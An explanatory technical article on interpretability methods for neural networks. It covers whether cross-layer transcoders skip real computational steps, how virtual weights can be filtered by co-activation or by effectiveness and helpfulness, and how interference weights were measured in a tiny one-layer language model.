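Neuron e is 1 if a is true and b is false, and neuron f is 1 if a is false and b is true. Neurons g and h do the same for c and d. If a XOR b and c XOR d are both true, the four values add up to 2 and the answer i is 1. Otherwise they add up to 1 or 0, and i is 0. The inputs, intermediate values and answer each have their own direction in the residual stream, so the network has no superposition or interference weights, and any error in the traced circuit must have a cause other than interference.

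A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs predicted the outputs of both layers perfectly, but with a strong enough sparsity penalty, none of its second-layer features was ever active. Its eight working features were all in the first layer and formed a lookup table. Four of them each activated on one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four activated when one of the XORs was false and cancelled the corresponding intermediate values.

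A graph based on this transcoder would connect the inputs directly to the answer. In the network, the second layer calculates the answer from the intermediate values e, f, g and h, and cutting the connection between the layers breaks the calculation. Transcoders trained separately for each layer also predicted the outputs perfectly, but the second layer's transcoder used the intermediate values, as the network does.

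### Why extra decoders cost so little

The sparsity penalty favors this shortcut. When a and c are true and b and d are false, a step-by-step description needs active features for e, g and i, but a single first-layer feature can write all three values. Because the penalty levels off for strongly active features, the shortcut incurs only about a third of the penalty.

Even without the levelling off, the shortcut would incur a smaller penalty. The penalty depends on the length of the vector formed by joining all of a feature's decoder vectors. If a feature has n decoder vectors of length one, the joined vector has length √n. One feature that writes to four layers therefore incurs a penalty of 2 units, while four separate features of the same strength incur a total of 4.

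Lange and colleagues suggest adding up the decoder lengths separately, so that four decoders would incur a penalty of 4 units. They had not tested this, but a reader who tried it on transcoders for the language model Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were distributed across layers. One possible reason is that a penalty that levels off still limits how much a strongly active feature is penalized, however researchers measure its decoders. Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. That would prevent long jumps and reduce the compute needed for training, but a feature could still skip steps within its range.

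### Evidence from language models

If the loss favours shortcuts, a cross-layer transcoder should have more active features in early layers than in later ones. Lange and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 small by training a cross-layer transcoder and, in an otherwise similar way, a separate transcoder for each layer. The cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the separate transcoders had similar numbers in every layer.

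The researchers then compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B on several dozen prompts. With the cross-layer transcoder, features in the first two layers supplied nearly all the positive contributions to the most likely output. With separate transcoders, the contributions built up steadily across the layers. This comparison is weaker than the one in GPT-2 small because the researchers used existing transcoders, which came from different developers and may differ in other ways.

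Neither result proves that the cross-layer transcoders skipped real steps. Sometimes several layers only strengthen the same feature, and cross-layer decoders are meant to represent this repetition once. To tell the two cases apart, Lange and colleagues propose blocking the information that passes from an earlier layer to a later one. The behaviour should persist if both layers only strengthen the same feature, but fail if the later layer transforms the earlier layer's result into something new.

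Their most detailed example comes from the MIT licence, a software licence that appears in many places online. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell". The graph from separate transcoders contained two important groups of late features. One promoted forms of the word "sell", such as "sold" and "selling". The other responded to lists of present-tense verbs and promoted more verbs in that tense. The graph suggested that the model combined general knowledge of grammar with some memorisation of the licence.

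The researchers found no counterpart in the cross-layer transcoder to the verb-list features. Its important features connected mainly to features in the first two layers, many of which only identified tokens. The resulting graph suggested that the model had memorised the text.

These accounts lead to different predictions about a new licence with similar grammar, so the researchers wrote one. The verb-list features were active on it, and suppressing them shifted the model's predictions from the present tense to forms such as "publishing" and "licensing". On the real licence, suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling". The features were also active at the expected positions in 11 of 20 other prompts with lists of present-tense verbs, and in none of 20 control prompts. This favours the general-grammar account. But nobody knows the true circuit, and the researchers accept that the separate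 transcoders may have added a step that is absent from the model. Olah's example shows that an ordinary transcoder can also learn a feature with no counterpart in the network.

### Does a wrong mechanism matter if the answers are right?

One reader of the study by Lange and colleagues argued that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. The reader suggested testing the toy network on inputs other than 1 and −1. A short calculation shows how a shortcut could fail there. Four first-layer features can produce the answer directly, one for each true combination:

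ReLU(±(a − b) ± (c − d) − 3)

Together they are correct on all 16 training inputs. But if a = 2, b = −1, c = 1 and d = 1, the network gives 1 and the shortcut gives 0.

Lange and colleagues found the proposed test interesting but considered faithfulness a stronger requirement. For example, two models could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Testing their answers would not tell them apart, but an explanation of how one works would be wrong about the other. The reader replied that they cared only about wrong predictions.

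Another reader questioned whether a one-step account of the toy network had to be unfaithful, and thought the licence example might show only that one transcoder had missed one feature. The researchers answered that the network takes two steps, so a one-step account can't explain how it works. They also argued that the loss makes similar omissions likely.

A shortcut that matches a model's answers on every input is good enough if the only goal is to predict them. But an auditor may want to know whether the model worked out an intermediate result or only recalled the answer, and an engineer may want to change that result. Both need to know the steps the model actually takes.

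*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) likewise argues that matching outputs can't show that a replacement model works the same way as the original. The paper treats an attribution graph as a hypothesis until researchers test it by intervening on the original model.

### Testing graphs by changing the network

Ameisen and colleagues ran such interventions on 20 prompts. They removed each feature in a graph from the original model, one at a time, and measured how much later features changed. They compared these changes with the influence the graph predicted over all paths. The Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree, was 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement. The graphs therefore predicted fairly well which features would have large effects. However, the comparison ignored signs, so it did not test whether the graphs correctly distinguished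 promotion from inhibition.

Some of this agreement is nearly guaranteed. With attention patterns frozen, a direct edge from feature A to feature B comes from fixed weights in the original model, so removing A will almost certainly change B as predicted. The more informative test is whether the change in B then affects feature C and the output as the graph predicts.

The researchers also tested the local replacement model as a whole by making matching changes in it and in the original model, then comparing the effects on later layers. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The errors compounded over later layers. The direction of the effects gradually became less accurate, while their size could become completely wrong, especially with larger transcoders. The researchers suspect this is partly because the rescaling factors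 are frozen in the local replacement model, whereas the original model adjusts them after a change.

Separate transcoders gave broadly similar results. Their errors were smaller one layer after the change, but the largest separate transcoders' errors then grew slightly faster than the cross-layer transcoder's. If cross-layer transcoders skipped important steps much more often than separate ones, we might expect them to do clearly worse on this test. They didn't, but an average over many changes could hide serious failures in particular circuits.

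The interventions in individual case studies were usually more successful than these averages suggest, but they were also less demanding tests. The researchers typically changed whole groups of features, tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. They often had to push features to negative strengths, because setting them to zero didn't change the output enough. They then checked whether other features and the output moved in the expected direction. With a fully faithful graph, they could predict how changing any feature at any layer would affect any other feature.

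Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, used stricter procedures for some of their tests on the image generator FLUX.1[schnell]. They traced its circuits with separate transcoders, and people judged the altered images without knowing which intervention had produced them. They selected graphs that suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the intervention later worked. In one experiment, they tried to correct the model's tendency to give objects particular colours. Changing features chosen from a graph worked more often than changing the target feature alone, and it destroyed the object less often than changing features chosen because they were active together. The graphs therefore helped the researchers find effective interventions, but an intervention can work even if the graph omits some intermediate steps.

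## Can connections be filtered by which features fire together?

A global circuit needs connections that hold for every input. The virtual weights along the residual stream are candidates because they are the same on every prompt. In an attribution graph, researchers remove interference by leaving out features that are inactive on the prompt. They can't do this for a global circuit, which isn't tied to a single prompt, so every feature stays connected to every later one, even if the two are never active together.

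To illustrate the problem, Ameisen and colleagues ranked the virtual weights of a feature that leads their 18-layer model to say the name of a game. A few of the largest weights made sense, such as those to another "say a game name" feature and to a feature for Ultimate frisbee. Many others led to features that were hard to interpret or had no clear link to games.

To see whether this was typical, the researchers checked all the connections of 1,000 features that are active on addition problems, using about 150 million tokens of text. Many of the largest positive weights, those beyond the 99.9999th percentile, joined features that were never active together, so these weights probably had no effect anywhere in the text. The researchers call this suggestive, because the sample may have missed tokens on which the weights are used. For example, in a transcoder with 10 million features, of which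 88 are active per token, two unrelated features of average frequency would coincide on average only about 0.01 times in 150 million tokens.

### Weighting connections by co-activation

One remedy is to combine each virtual weight with data on how often its two features are active together. On a single token, feature i contributes aᵢVᵢⱼ to feature j, where aᵢ is the strength of feature i and Vᵢⱼ is the virtual weight between them. If feature j stays inactive, the contribution has no further effect, so it counts as zero. The average over many tokens is the expected residual attribution, or ERA:

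ERA = E[aᵢ × 1(aⱼ > 0)] × Vᵢⱼ

Here E means the average over all tokens, and 1(aⱼ > 0) equals 1 when the target is active and 0 when it isn't. The virtual weight is the same on every token, so researchers can calculate the average first and then multiply by the weight. Dunefsky and colleagues had computed the same quantity for their transcoders. This quantity is similar to the average of one edge over many attribution graphs, but it leaves out paths through attention heads.

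ERA gives a barely active target as much weight as a strongly active one. Weak activations often have little to do with a feature's main meaning, so Ameisen and colleagues introduced a second version, target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

TWERA = (E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]) × Vᵢⱼ

The fraction is the source's average strength across tokens, with each token weighted by the target's strength. Dividing by E[aⱼ] keeps targets from ranking higher merely because they are active more often.

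Suppose a text has ten tokens, and a game feature is active on two of them, at strength 4 on the first and strength 1 on the second. Four earlier features have virtual weights to it:

| Source feature | Where it is active | Virtual weight | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax forms | Strength 3 on two tokens where the game feature is inactive | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chess | Strength 3 on the first token | 0.5 | 0.15 | 1.2 |
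| Cooking | Strength 3 on the second token | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| English prose | Strength 10 on all ten tokens | 0.15 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

The tax feature has by far the largest virtual weight, but it is never active at the same time as the game feature, so its ERA and TWERA are both zero. Chess and cooking have the same ERA, but chess has a much higher TWERA because it is active when the game feature is strongest.

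When Ameisen and colleagues ranked the connections of the real game feature by TWERA, many more of the top ones made sense. The connections to the other game feature and to Ultimate frisbee stayed near the top, and many unrelated ones dropped out. The virtual weights therefore contained useful information that interference had obscured. In May 2026, Anthropic also used TWERA rankings to tell lookalike features apart by their downstream connections.

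### Small weights with high scores

The English prose feature in the invented example has the smallest virtual weight but the highest TWERA because it is strong and always active. Ameisen and colleagues found the same effect in real models, where many extremely small virtual weights had high TWERA scores. Besides removing large interference weights, the method therefore changes which connections look important, and the new order depends heavily on the co-activation data.

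Co-activation also does not show that a connection is useful. Two features may often fire together because their subjects often appear together, and superposition may also have given them an accidental virtual weight. TWERA would keep that weight and might even rank it highly. It is better at finding unused weights than harmful ones.

*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain et al., 2025) objects that the scores depend on the dataset used to calculate them. This is a serious problem for finding rare behaviour. A connection that matters only on unusual prompts would score close to zero on ordinary text, and an auditor who relied on the ranking would probably never look at it.

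Their own method, WeightLens, doesn't need a dataset. It keeps only the outlier virtual weights, then tests them by running the model. To describe a feature in GPT-2, for instance, they look for tokens whose connection to it is at least four standard deviations from the average. They also add tokens that activate earlier features whose connections to it are at least three standard deviations from the average. They then run the model on each candidate token and keep only those that activate the feature.

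The second step is necessary because some outliers will be due to chance. Among 16,384 normally distributed random weights, about 22 would be more than three standard deviations above the average. Golimblevskaia and colleagues report that their descriptions of features that respond to particular tokens are as good as or better than those from existing methods. But the method can't describe a feature that depends on context, since no single token reliably activates it. It would also miss real weights that don't stand out, such as many from the base64 feature that Bricken and colleagues studied.

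### Connections that keep a feature inactive

Filtering by co-activation discards the most effective inhibitory connections along with the interference. If one feature reliably prevents another from becoming active, the two are never active together, so their ERA and TWERA are zero. Two features that are never active together because their subjects are unrelated get the same score.

Filtering connections by which features fire together could miss, for example, those through which Haiku's features for familiar people suppress its "can't answer" features. Attribution graphs leave these connections out too. Ameisen and colleagues point out that moving to global circuits doesn't by itself solve the problem. A large negative weight between features that never fire together is particularly ambiguous, because the weight may be what prevents them from doing so.

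One solution is to ask what the target would have done without the connection:

effect = f(total input) − f(total input − contribution)

Here f is the activation function, which returns zero for inputs below the feature's threshold. Suppose other features contribute 2 to a target with a threshold of zero, and an inhibitory connection contributes −3. The total is −1, so the target is inactive and ERA counts the connection as zero. Without the connection, the target would be active at 2, so the connection's effect is 0 − 2 = −2. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* uses this correction for weights that lead to features.

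The correction takes more computation because the source's effect on the target depends on everything else the target receives. Researchers have to recalculate that effect on every token where the source is active, instead of multiplying the weight by one average for each pair. This is feasible in a tiny model but much harder with millions of features.

### Restricting the circuit to addition

Researchers can also leave the weights alone and study fewer features. Ameisen and colleagues did this for addition, using 10,000 prompts such as "calc: 36+59=" that cover every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. For Haiku, they kept only features that were active on at least 10 of these prompts and examined the virtual weights between them. In the 18-layer model, 2,931 features were prominent on these problems. These features form at most about 4.3 million pairs, counting each pair once, compared with about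 50 trillion for a full set of 10 million features.

Another advantage of addition is that researchers can test every possible input. They can draw each feature's strength as a 100-by-100 grid, with one square for each addition problem, and the grid describes the feature completely within that domain. With text, they have to guess a feature's meaning from a sample of passages.

Most of the connections between these features made sense, and the features formed three stages. "Add" features detect one of the two numbers, either exactly or by its last digit or approximate size. Lookup-table features respond to combinations, such as one number ending in 6 and the other ending in 9. Sum features represent properties of the answer, such as a last digit of 5 or a value of about 92. A feature for saying a number that ends in 5 receives input from the lookup-table features for 6 + 9, 7 + 8, and other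 pairs whose sum ends in 5. The virtual weights show all of these connections, only one of which is visible on a single prompt.

The middle stage is necessary because a feature adds up its inputs before applying its threshold. Suppose a single feature could detect every pair of numbers that adds up to 5, using one contribution from each number:

input(1 + 4) + input(2 + 3) = input(1 + 3) + input(2 + 4)

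The feature's inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 contain the same four contributions as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the two totals must be equal. If the input is above the feature's threshold for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be above the threshold for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, which don't add up to 5. The model therefore has to detect particular combinations first and then group those that give the same answer.

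The researchers tested the circuit by reversing the strengths of some features on the prompt 36 + 59. When they reversed the features for a last digit of 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit was still right, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. This fits the idea that the model calculates the last digit and the approximate size separately. But reversing the features for a last digit of 9 gave 91, although 6 + 6 ends in 2, so the explanation is incomplete.

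Restricting the domain also avoids part of the problem with inhibition. An addition feature stays in the set if it is active on enough sums, so a strong inhibitory weight between two of these features remains visible even if they are never active together. For the same reason, the method can keep interference between features that are never active together. It is also harder to apply to other domains, because few have a complete list of inputs. Ameisen and colleagues had some success outside arithmetic, where they found that the inputs to Haiku's features for harmful requests came from features for many specific kinds of harm, but for the most part they still found global connections difficult to understand.

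### Addition as rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied the same task but began with how models represent numbers. They used Fourier analysis, which describes a pattern as a sum of waves, to look for repeating patterns in these representations. They concluded that models represent a number as a helix, which combines a straight line for the number's size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers.

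On a circle that repeats every 10, each step is 36 degrees. In the sum 36 + 59, 36 is at the same position as 6, which is 216 degrees, and 59 is at the same position as 9, which is 324 degrees. The angles add up to 540 degrees, the same position as 180 degrees, which represents 5, the last digit of 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the "Clock" algorithm because adding numbers works like moving the hand of a clock.

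"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" reports that in GPT-J, an open-weight language model, MLP layers 14 to 18 turn the helices for the two numbers being added into a helix for their sum. Layers 19 to 27 and a few attention heads then use it to produce the answer. The helix for the sum has only nine parameters, but in some layers it describes the activations on the last token better than a standard statistical summary with 27 dimensions.

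The two accounts overlap. Ameisen and colleagues regard their features as high- and low-precision versions of the Clock method, and some of the features repeat at regular intervals. Others, such as features for numbers that start with 9 or 95, don't fit that account. They also suspect that some of their less important, roughly periodic features are only by-products of how the transcoder divides up a periodic representation. The helix describes what the model represents more compactly, while the features show which combinations of digits lead to which answers. Because the two studies traced different models, we can't tell from comparing them which description is closer to the mechanism.

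### Testing the filters on a known circuit

The tests above mostly depend on whether a connection makes sense to a person. In their toy model of a random circuit, Olah and colleagues could instead compare the filters with each weight's measured effect on the loss. They ranked the weights by size, by expected attribution, by target-weighted expected attribution, and by how often the source and target features were active together. They counted a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001.

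Olah and colleagues first compared precision, the share of the selected weights that are real, with recall, the share of the real weights that the filter selects. But recall counts every real weight equally, however much it affects the loss. If there are two real weights, and removing one raises the loss by 0.1 while removing the other raises it by 0.001, a filter that finds only the first has a recall of 50 per cent but captures 99 per cent of the total effect. They therefore replaced recall with "loss gain", the sum of the selected weights' separate effects on the loss. By this measure, the filters that take little compute looked much more promising.

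The toy model may be a hard test for filters that use co-activation. Each of its input features is active 30 per cent of the time, so even unrelated features often fire together. In a language model, most unrelated features almost never fire together, which is how these filters distinguish them from related ones.

Arora and colleagues tested the same four filters on their reproduction of the toy model, alongside methods that learn which weights to keep. Their own method, Matryoshka attribution, gives every weight a score that starts at zero. At each training step, it picks a random number k, keeps roughly the k weights with the highest scores, and adjusts all the scores to lower the resulting loss. Because k varies, the scores must work for both small and large sets. The smaller sets fit inside the larger ones, like matryoshka dolls.

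Training by gradients requires a gradual choice, so the method keeps a fraction of each weight:

fraction kept = σ(score + c)

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the method chooses the constant c so that the fractions add up to k. If three weights have scores of 2, 0 and −1, the fractions for k = 1 are about 0.68, 0.22 and 0.10. For k = 2, they rise to about 0.93, 0.65 and 0.41. The order stays the same, and the method keeps more of every weight as k grows.

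The method therefore scores weights by their effect in combination with others, whereas Olah and colleagues removed one weight at a time. Matryoshka attribution did far better than the four filters that need little compute, and so did Expected Gradients, an existing method that averages gradients measured with the weights partly removed. Both came close to the best possible score at finding weights that matter when removed one at a time. A gradient-based method was best at recovering the weights of the true circuit. Matryoshka attribution was best when the researchers kept only the highest-scoring weights and removed all the others together. Some of these reduced models had a lower loss than the full toy model, because the method also ranked the interference weights by how much harm they did.

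The method succeeds in that last test partly because it trains on almost the same objective. The bigger obstacle is scale. The toy model has 16,384 virtual weights, but a transcoder with 10 million features would need up to about 50 trillion scores. In language models, Arora and colleagues have applied the method to units such as neurons, attention heads and rows of weight matrices, but not to the virtual weights between transcoder features.

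## What has been measured in a trained language model?

Researchers can measure what each connection in a trained language model does to the model's predictions, even though nobody has a list of its true connections. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson did this for a transformer small enough that they could calculate all its virtual weights.

### A small model with every connection written out

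The researchers trained this one-layer model, which has 2.9 million weights, on about 98 million tokens of English text and code. Its loss was still falling when they stopped. They left out normalization, a standard step that rescales the residual stream by a factor that depends on the input. Without it, every path through the model is a fixed product of matrices, so the virtual weights are exact.

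The study used such a small model because the most accurate ways of measuring a weight's effect take a great deal of computation. A single layer also lets researchers examine the direct connections from input tokens to output token scores without a sparse autoencoder, because it is already clear what each token is. Any interference in those connections therefore can't be caused by badly extracted features.

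Only the MLP layer needed a substitute, and the researchers trained a transcoder with 4,096 features for it. At each step, the model reads one of 4,096 tokens at one of 1,024 positions, which makes 5,120 possible inputs. The virtual weights between inputs, features and output tokens fall into six families:

| Family | What each weight connects | Weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens→Logits | An input directly to an output token | 21.0 |
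| Tokens→Features | An input directly to a transcoder feature | 21.0 |
| Features→Logits | A transcoder feature to an output token | 16.8 |
| Tokens→OV→Logits | An input to an output token, through one of the four attention heads | 83.9 |
| Tokens→OV→Features | An input to a transcoder feature, through one of the heads | 83.9 |
| QK | Two inputs, whose pairing raises or lowers one head's attention score | 104.9 |

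"Tokens" in these names includes positions. The total is about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the number of weights in the model.

The researchers added the transcoder's error back at every token, as in a local replacement model, so the expanded model's outputs matched the original's exactly. They did not score the error.

### Completing ACETYLCHOLINE

The training text includes some academic titles in capitals, and the model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the name of a neurotransmitter. At the last step it has just read the token "IN" and has to predict "E". The score for each possible next token is the sum of three contributions. One comes directly from the current token and its position, one through the attention layer and one through the MLP layer.

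The model predicts "E" because it is the only continuation that the direct, attention and MLP paths all score fairly highly. The direct path gives its highest score to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the MLP path to "ATION".

Some of these preferences look like mistakes, but it's impossible to tell from a single prompt. "ATION" is wrong here because ACETYLCHOLINATION isn't a word, but it could be a sensible guess in a word such as COMBINATION. The strangest connection is from the token "IN", whose largest direct weight to any output token is to "utions", a lower-case word ending. Someone reading the weights would conclude that the model had learned to expect "utions" after "IN". Either the model has learned a pattern that people would overlook, or the connection is a by-product of representing 4,096 tokens in 256 dimensions.

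### Effectiveness

To decide between these explanations, the researchers measured two properties of virtual weights. Effectiveness is how much a weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. For a weight to an output token, the formula is

effectiveness = ½ × w² × E[s² × p × (1 − p)]

Here w is the virtual weight, s is the strength of the source, p is the probability the model assigns to the target token, and E is the average over all the tokens of a large text. For an input token, s is 1 when the token is present and 0 otherwise. For a feature, s is its activation. For a path through an attention head, s is the total attention the head gives to the source token.

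The result estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions with and without the weight. This divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is measured in nats, like the loss. If the loss rises by 0.01 nats, the model gives the correct token about 1 per cent less probability on average.

The factor p × (1 − p) makes effectiveness very different from size. It is close to zero when the target token is almost impossible or almost certain, because a small push then hardly changes the probabilities. Suppose that "IN" has a weight of 0.5 to a token with a probability of 0.2, and a weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.0001. Each time "IN" appears, the two weights score

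½ × 0.5² × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.02

½ × 1² × 0.0001 × 0.9999 ≈ 0.00005

The second weight is twice as large as the first but 400 times less effective. If "IN" makes up one token in 1,000, averaging over the whole text divides both scores by 1,000 and leaves the ratio the same.

The researchers calculated this score for all 331 million weights over about 537 million tokens. This took little computation for weights to output tokens, because the average in the formula does not contain w. They calculated the average for every pair in one pass through the text, then multiplied each average by w².

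The researchers calculate the effectiveness of a weight that leads to a feature in two steps. They first calculate how much the feature's strength would change without the weight, then how much that change would alter the output probabilities. For a QK weight, they calculate how removing it would redistribute a head's attention. Suppose a token receives half of a head's attention, and a QK weight contributes 1 to its attention score. Without that weight, the token's share would fall from 0.50 to about 0.27, and the other tokens would receive the difference. If those tokens have the same effect on the output as the original token, the QK weight has no effectiveness, however large it is.

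Effectiveness serves much the same purpose as co-activation scores such as TWERA, and the researchers found that it gives similar values to a version of expected attribution. It improves on them mainly by following a contribution all the way to the output, so a connection that regularly excites a feature can still score low if that feature doesn't affect the model's predictions.

### Helpfulness

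Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when researchers remove a weight. They used the same measure in the toy models, where it was one of the two definitions of interference. For a weight to an output token there is again an exact formula:

helpfulness = E[log(1 − p × (1 − e^(−sw))) + sw × 1(target comes next)]

The last factor is 1 if the target token is the actual next token and 0 otherwise. The second term therefore measures what the model loses when it no longer promotes the correct token. The first term applies on every token. If w is positive, removing it lowers the target's score and leaves more probability for all the other tokens, so the first term is negative.

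Take the weight of 0.5 to a token with a probability of 0.2. When another token comes next, removing the weight lowers the loss by 0.082. When the target comes next, removing it raises the loss by 0.5 − 0.082 = 0.418. The average depends on how often the target really follows:

| How often the target comes next | Effectiveness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent of the time | 0.02 | 0.2 × 0.418 − 0.8 × 0.082 = 0.018 |
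| 10 per cent of the time | 0.02 | 0.1 × 0.418 − 0.9 × 0.082 = −0.032 |

The weight is equally effective in both cases, but it helps in the first and does harm in the second, where the model overestimates the token. For small changes, the two measures are related by

helpfulness ≈ effectiveness + E[sw × (1(target comes next) − p)]

The added term compares how often the target comes next with how often the model predicts it. If training could adjust each virtual weight separately, it would bring this term to zero for every weight to an output token. Because effectiveness is never negative, none of those weights would then be harmful. Training can't do this because the virtual weights all depend on a much smaller set of parameters. Some weights in this model may also be harmful because its training was unfinished.

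Helpfulness is much harder to measure than effectiveness. Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, and even a weight that clearly helps on average lowers the loss in some batches of 16,384 tokens and raises it in others. The researchers needed about a billion tokens to determine reliably whether weights in a random sample help or hurt on average. Weights that don't lead directly to an output token also have no helpfulness formula that takes little compute.

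### When large weights can be trusted

The weight from "IN" to "utions" is interference. "Utions" never follows "IN" in the model's training set, so the second term in the helpfulness formula is always zero and the weight can only do harm. It does little harm, because other paths almost always rule the token out. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". The researchers believe this is the first time anyone has identified an interference weight in a trained transformer by measuring its effect on the training loss.

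If we rank the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "utions" is no longer at the top, and "E" moves up to second place behind "T", which follows "IN" more often. The other top tokens are also in capitals and could plausibly continue a word. For the top few weights, this ranking largely agrees with a ranking by helpfulness.

The weights vary far more in effectiveness than in size. A typical direct weight from "IN" is about a third as large as the largest one, but its effectiveness is about 1/10,000 of the maximum. Effectiveness values are spread continuously over ten orders of magnitude, with no gap between effective and ineffective weights, so any cut-off has to be chosen.

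Elsewhere in the same model, large weights can also be a good guide to what a feature does. One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text. Its largest positive weights are to the full stop used in East Asian writing and to byte tokens that begin the encoding of Chinese characters. Its strongest negative weights are to tokens such as " European" and " fran". These weights make sense for a feature that predicts more Chinese, and measurements confirm that the largest ones are helpful. Ranking the weights by effectiveness instead of size changes the list very little.

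Effectiveness can also fail to separate useful connections from harmful ones. One feature responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French. Its largest weights are to tokens in Arabic script, and these weights are either ineffective or harmful. Ranking by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down but leaves other harmful weights near the top, mixed with the helpful ones. The definition of effectiveness allows harmful weights to rank high, because a weight has to change the predictions to do harm.

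### A feature controlled by inhibition

The connections that activate a feature can be harder to interpret than the ones that lead to output tokens. For example, one feature responds strongly to newline tokens and weakly to a few kinds of blank space. Its 50 strongest activations all occur in repeated blocks of declarations in code, such as lists of variables. It predicts more newlines and blank space.

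The feature's incoming weights instead suggest that it becomes active at certain places in the text, because the largest positive ones come from positions. The weight from the newline token is positive but small, and many others are larger. The strongest negative weights come from blank-space tokens, although the feature is weakly active on some of them.

The position weights are misleading because position also affects the feature through the attention heads, and this contribution almost cancels the direct one. When one rises by 1, the other falls by about 0.99, and their sum never exceeds about 30 per cent of what the feature needs to become active. A researcher who examined only the direct weights would mistake them for a mechanism.

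When the incoming weights are ranked by effectiveness or helpfulness, the blank-space and newline tokens come first, and these do explain when the feature is active. Most of the feature's input comes from attention heads. At both newlines and blank spaces, the heads attend to earlier pieces of code such as "public" and ");", and they contribute about the same amount. The direct weights then determine which tokens activate the feature. Suppose the heads contribute 5 and the feature needs 3 to become active. A newline adds 0.2, which brings the total to 5.2 and activates the feature, while a tab adds −4, which brings the total to 1 and leaves it off.

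The feature therefore detects "newline in code" mostly by suppressing its response to other inputs that look similar. Where this suppression keeps the feature inactive, ERA would miss it, but effectiveness counts it. Across the model, inhibitory (negative) weights account for about 30 per cent of the total effectiveness of all the virtual weights.

### Helpful and harmful weights across the model

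Individual features might be unusual, so the researchers also sampled 1,111 weights from the six families. They spread the sample across the whole range of effectiveness, sampling the extremes more finely, and measured each weight's helpfulness over a billion tokens.

The weights with the lowest effectiveness had almost no effect on the loss, as expected. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the range, and only helpful weights remained at the top. In every family, the most effective helpful weights were about ten or more times as effective as any harmful one. The size of the virtual weights did not consistently separate helpful weights from harmful ones.

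This is partly because effectiveness grows with the square of a weight's contribution, while the term that can make a weight harmful grows only in proportion to it. A very effective weight can therefore be harmful only if the model's predictions are badly wrong whenever the weight is in use, and training corrects such large, frequent errors first. It does little to correct a weight like the one from "IN" to "utions", which hardly ever changes an output.

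A second sample, of 7,765 weights drawn at random, shows how common each kind is. In this sample, 47.6 per cent of the weights had a positive average helpfulness, 12.7 per cent were dead, and nearly all the rest had a negative average. Many of these averages are tiny, but tens of per cent of the weights remained when the researchers counted only those whose helpfulness they could distinguish statistically from zero.

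In total, helpful weights reduce the model's loss much more than harmful ones increase it. In the random sample, the positive values summed to about 13 times the negative ones. If the effects of all 331 million weights were additive, the harmful ones would raise the model's loss by roughly half a nat, compared with a total loss of 3.38. This is only a rough guide, since a few extreme weights dominate such sums and the effects of removing weights aren't additive.

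### Removing the ineffective weights

If interference were the main obstacle, removing it should leave a circuit small enough to read. The researchers removed virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text that the model had not seen in training:

| Share of weights kept | Number kept | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 55 per cent | 182 million | 0.0001 |
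| 30 per cent | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 15 per cent | 50 million | 0.070 |

Removing the least effective 70 per cent of the virtual weights barely increases the model's loss, and removing 85 per cent increases it by less than 0.1 nats. If all the virtual weights contributed equally to the model's improvement over guessing, each would contribute about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ nats. Every weight in the least effective 70 per cent has an effectiveness of less than a hundredth of that.

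Removing the smallest weights first gave much worse results at every level than removing the least effective first. The same was true within each family of weights, except for the negative weights from features to output tokens. So effectiveness is a better filter than size. But with only 1 per cent of its weights left, about as many as the original transformer has, the expanded model made much worse predictions.

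A more accurate filter might do better. Measuring the helpfulness of every weight would take too much computation even in this model, but the researchers could estimate the result from their random sample. They asked how many weights they would have to keep to preserve a given share of the total positive helpfulness:

| Share of total helpfulness kept | Share of weights needed | Number of weights |
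|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 2.43 per cent | 8 million |
| 99 per cent | 13.6 per cent | 45 million |

The smaller figure is much more encouraging than the pruning results, but it would still leave nearly three times as many weights as the original model. It also holds only if removing many weights together has the same effect as removing them one at a time. Nobody knows how much helpfulness an explanation has to preserve. Someone studying a single behaviour might accept losing 10 per cent of the helpfulness, but someone checking a model for unexpected behaviour might also need the weak connections.

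### Why the remaining circuit is still large

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* concludes that removing interference is necessary but not sufficient for reading a network's global circuits. Roughly half of the weights help at least slightly, so the researchers doubt that better scoring would leave a much smaller set. They think the problem is the basis, the units between which they calculate the weights.

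The same computation can need many connections in one basis and few in another. Suppose a model learns that tokens that end a word usually come before tokens that begin one. If 100 tokens end words and 1,000 begin them, the rule takes 100,000 weights between individual tokens. Each weight is small but helpful, so no filter should remove any of them. With one unit for "ends a word" and another for "begins a word", the same rule takes 100 connections into the first unit, one between the two units, and 1,000 out of the second. The researchers suggest that units for languages or parts of speech might simplify their model in this way.

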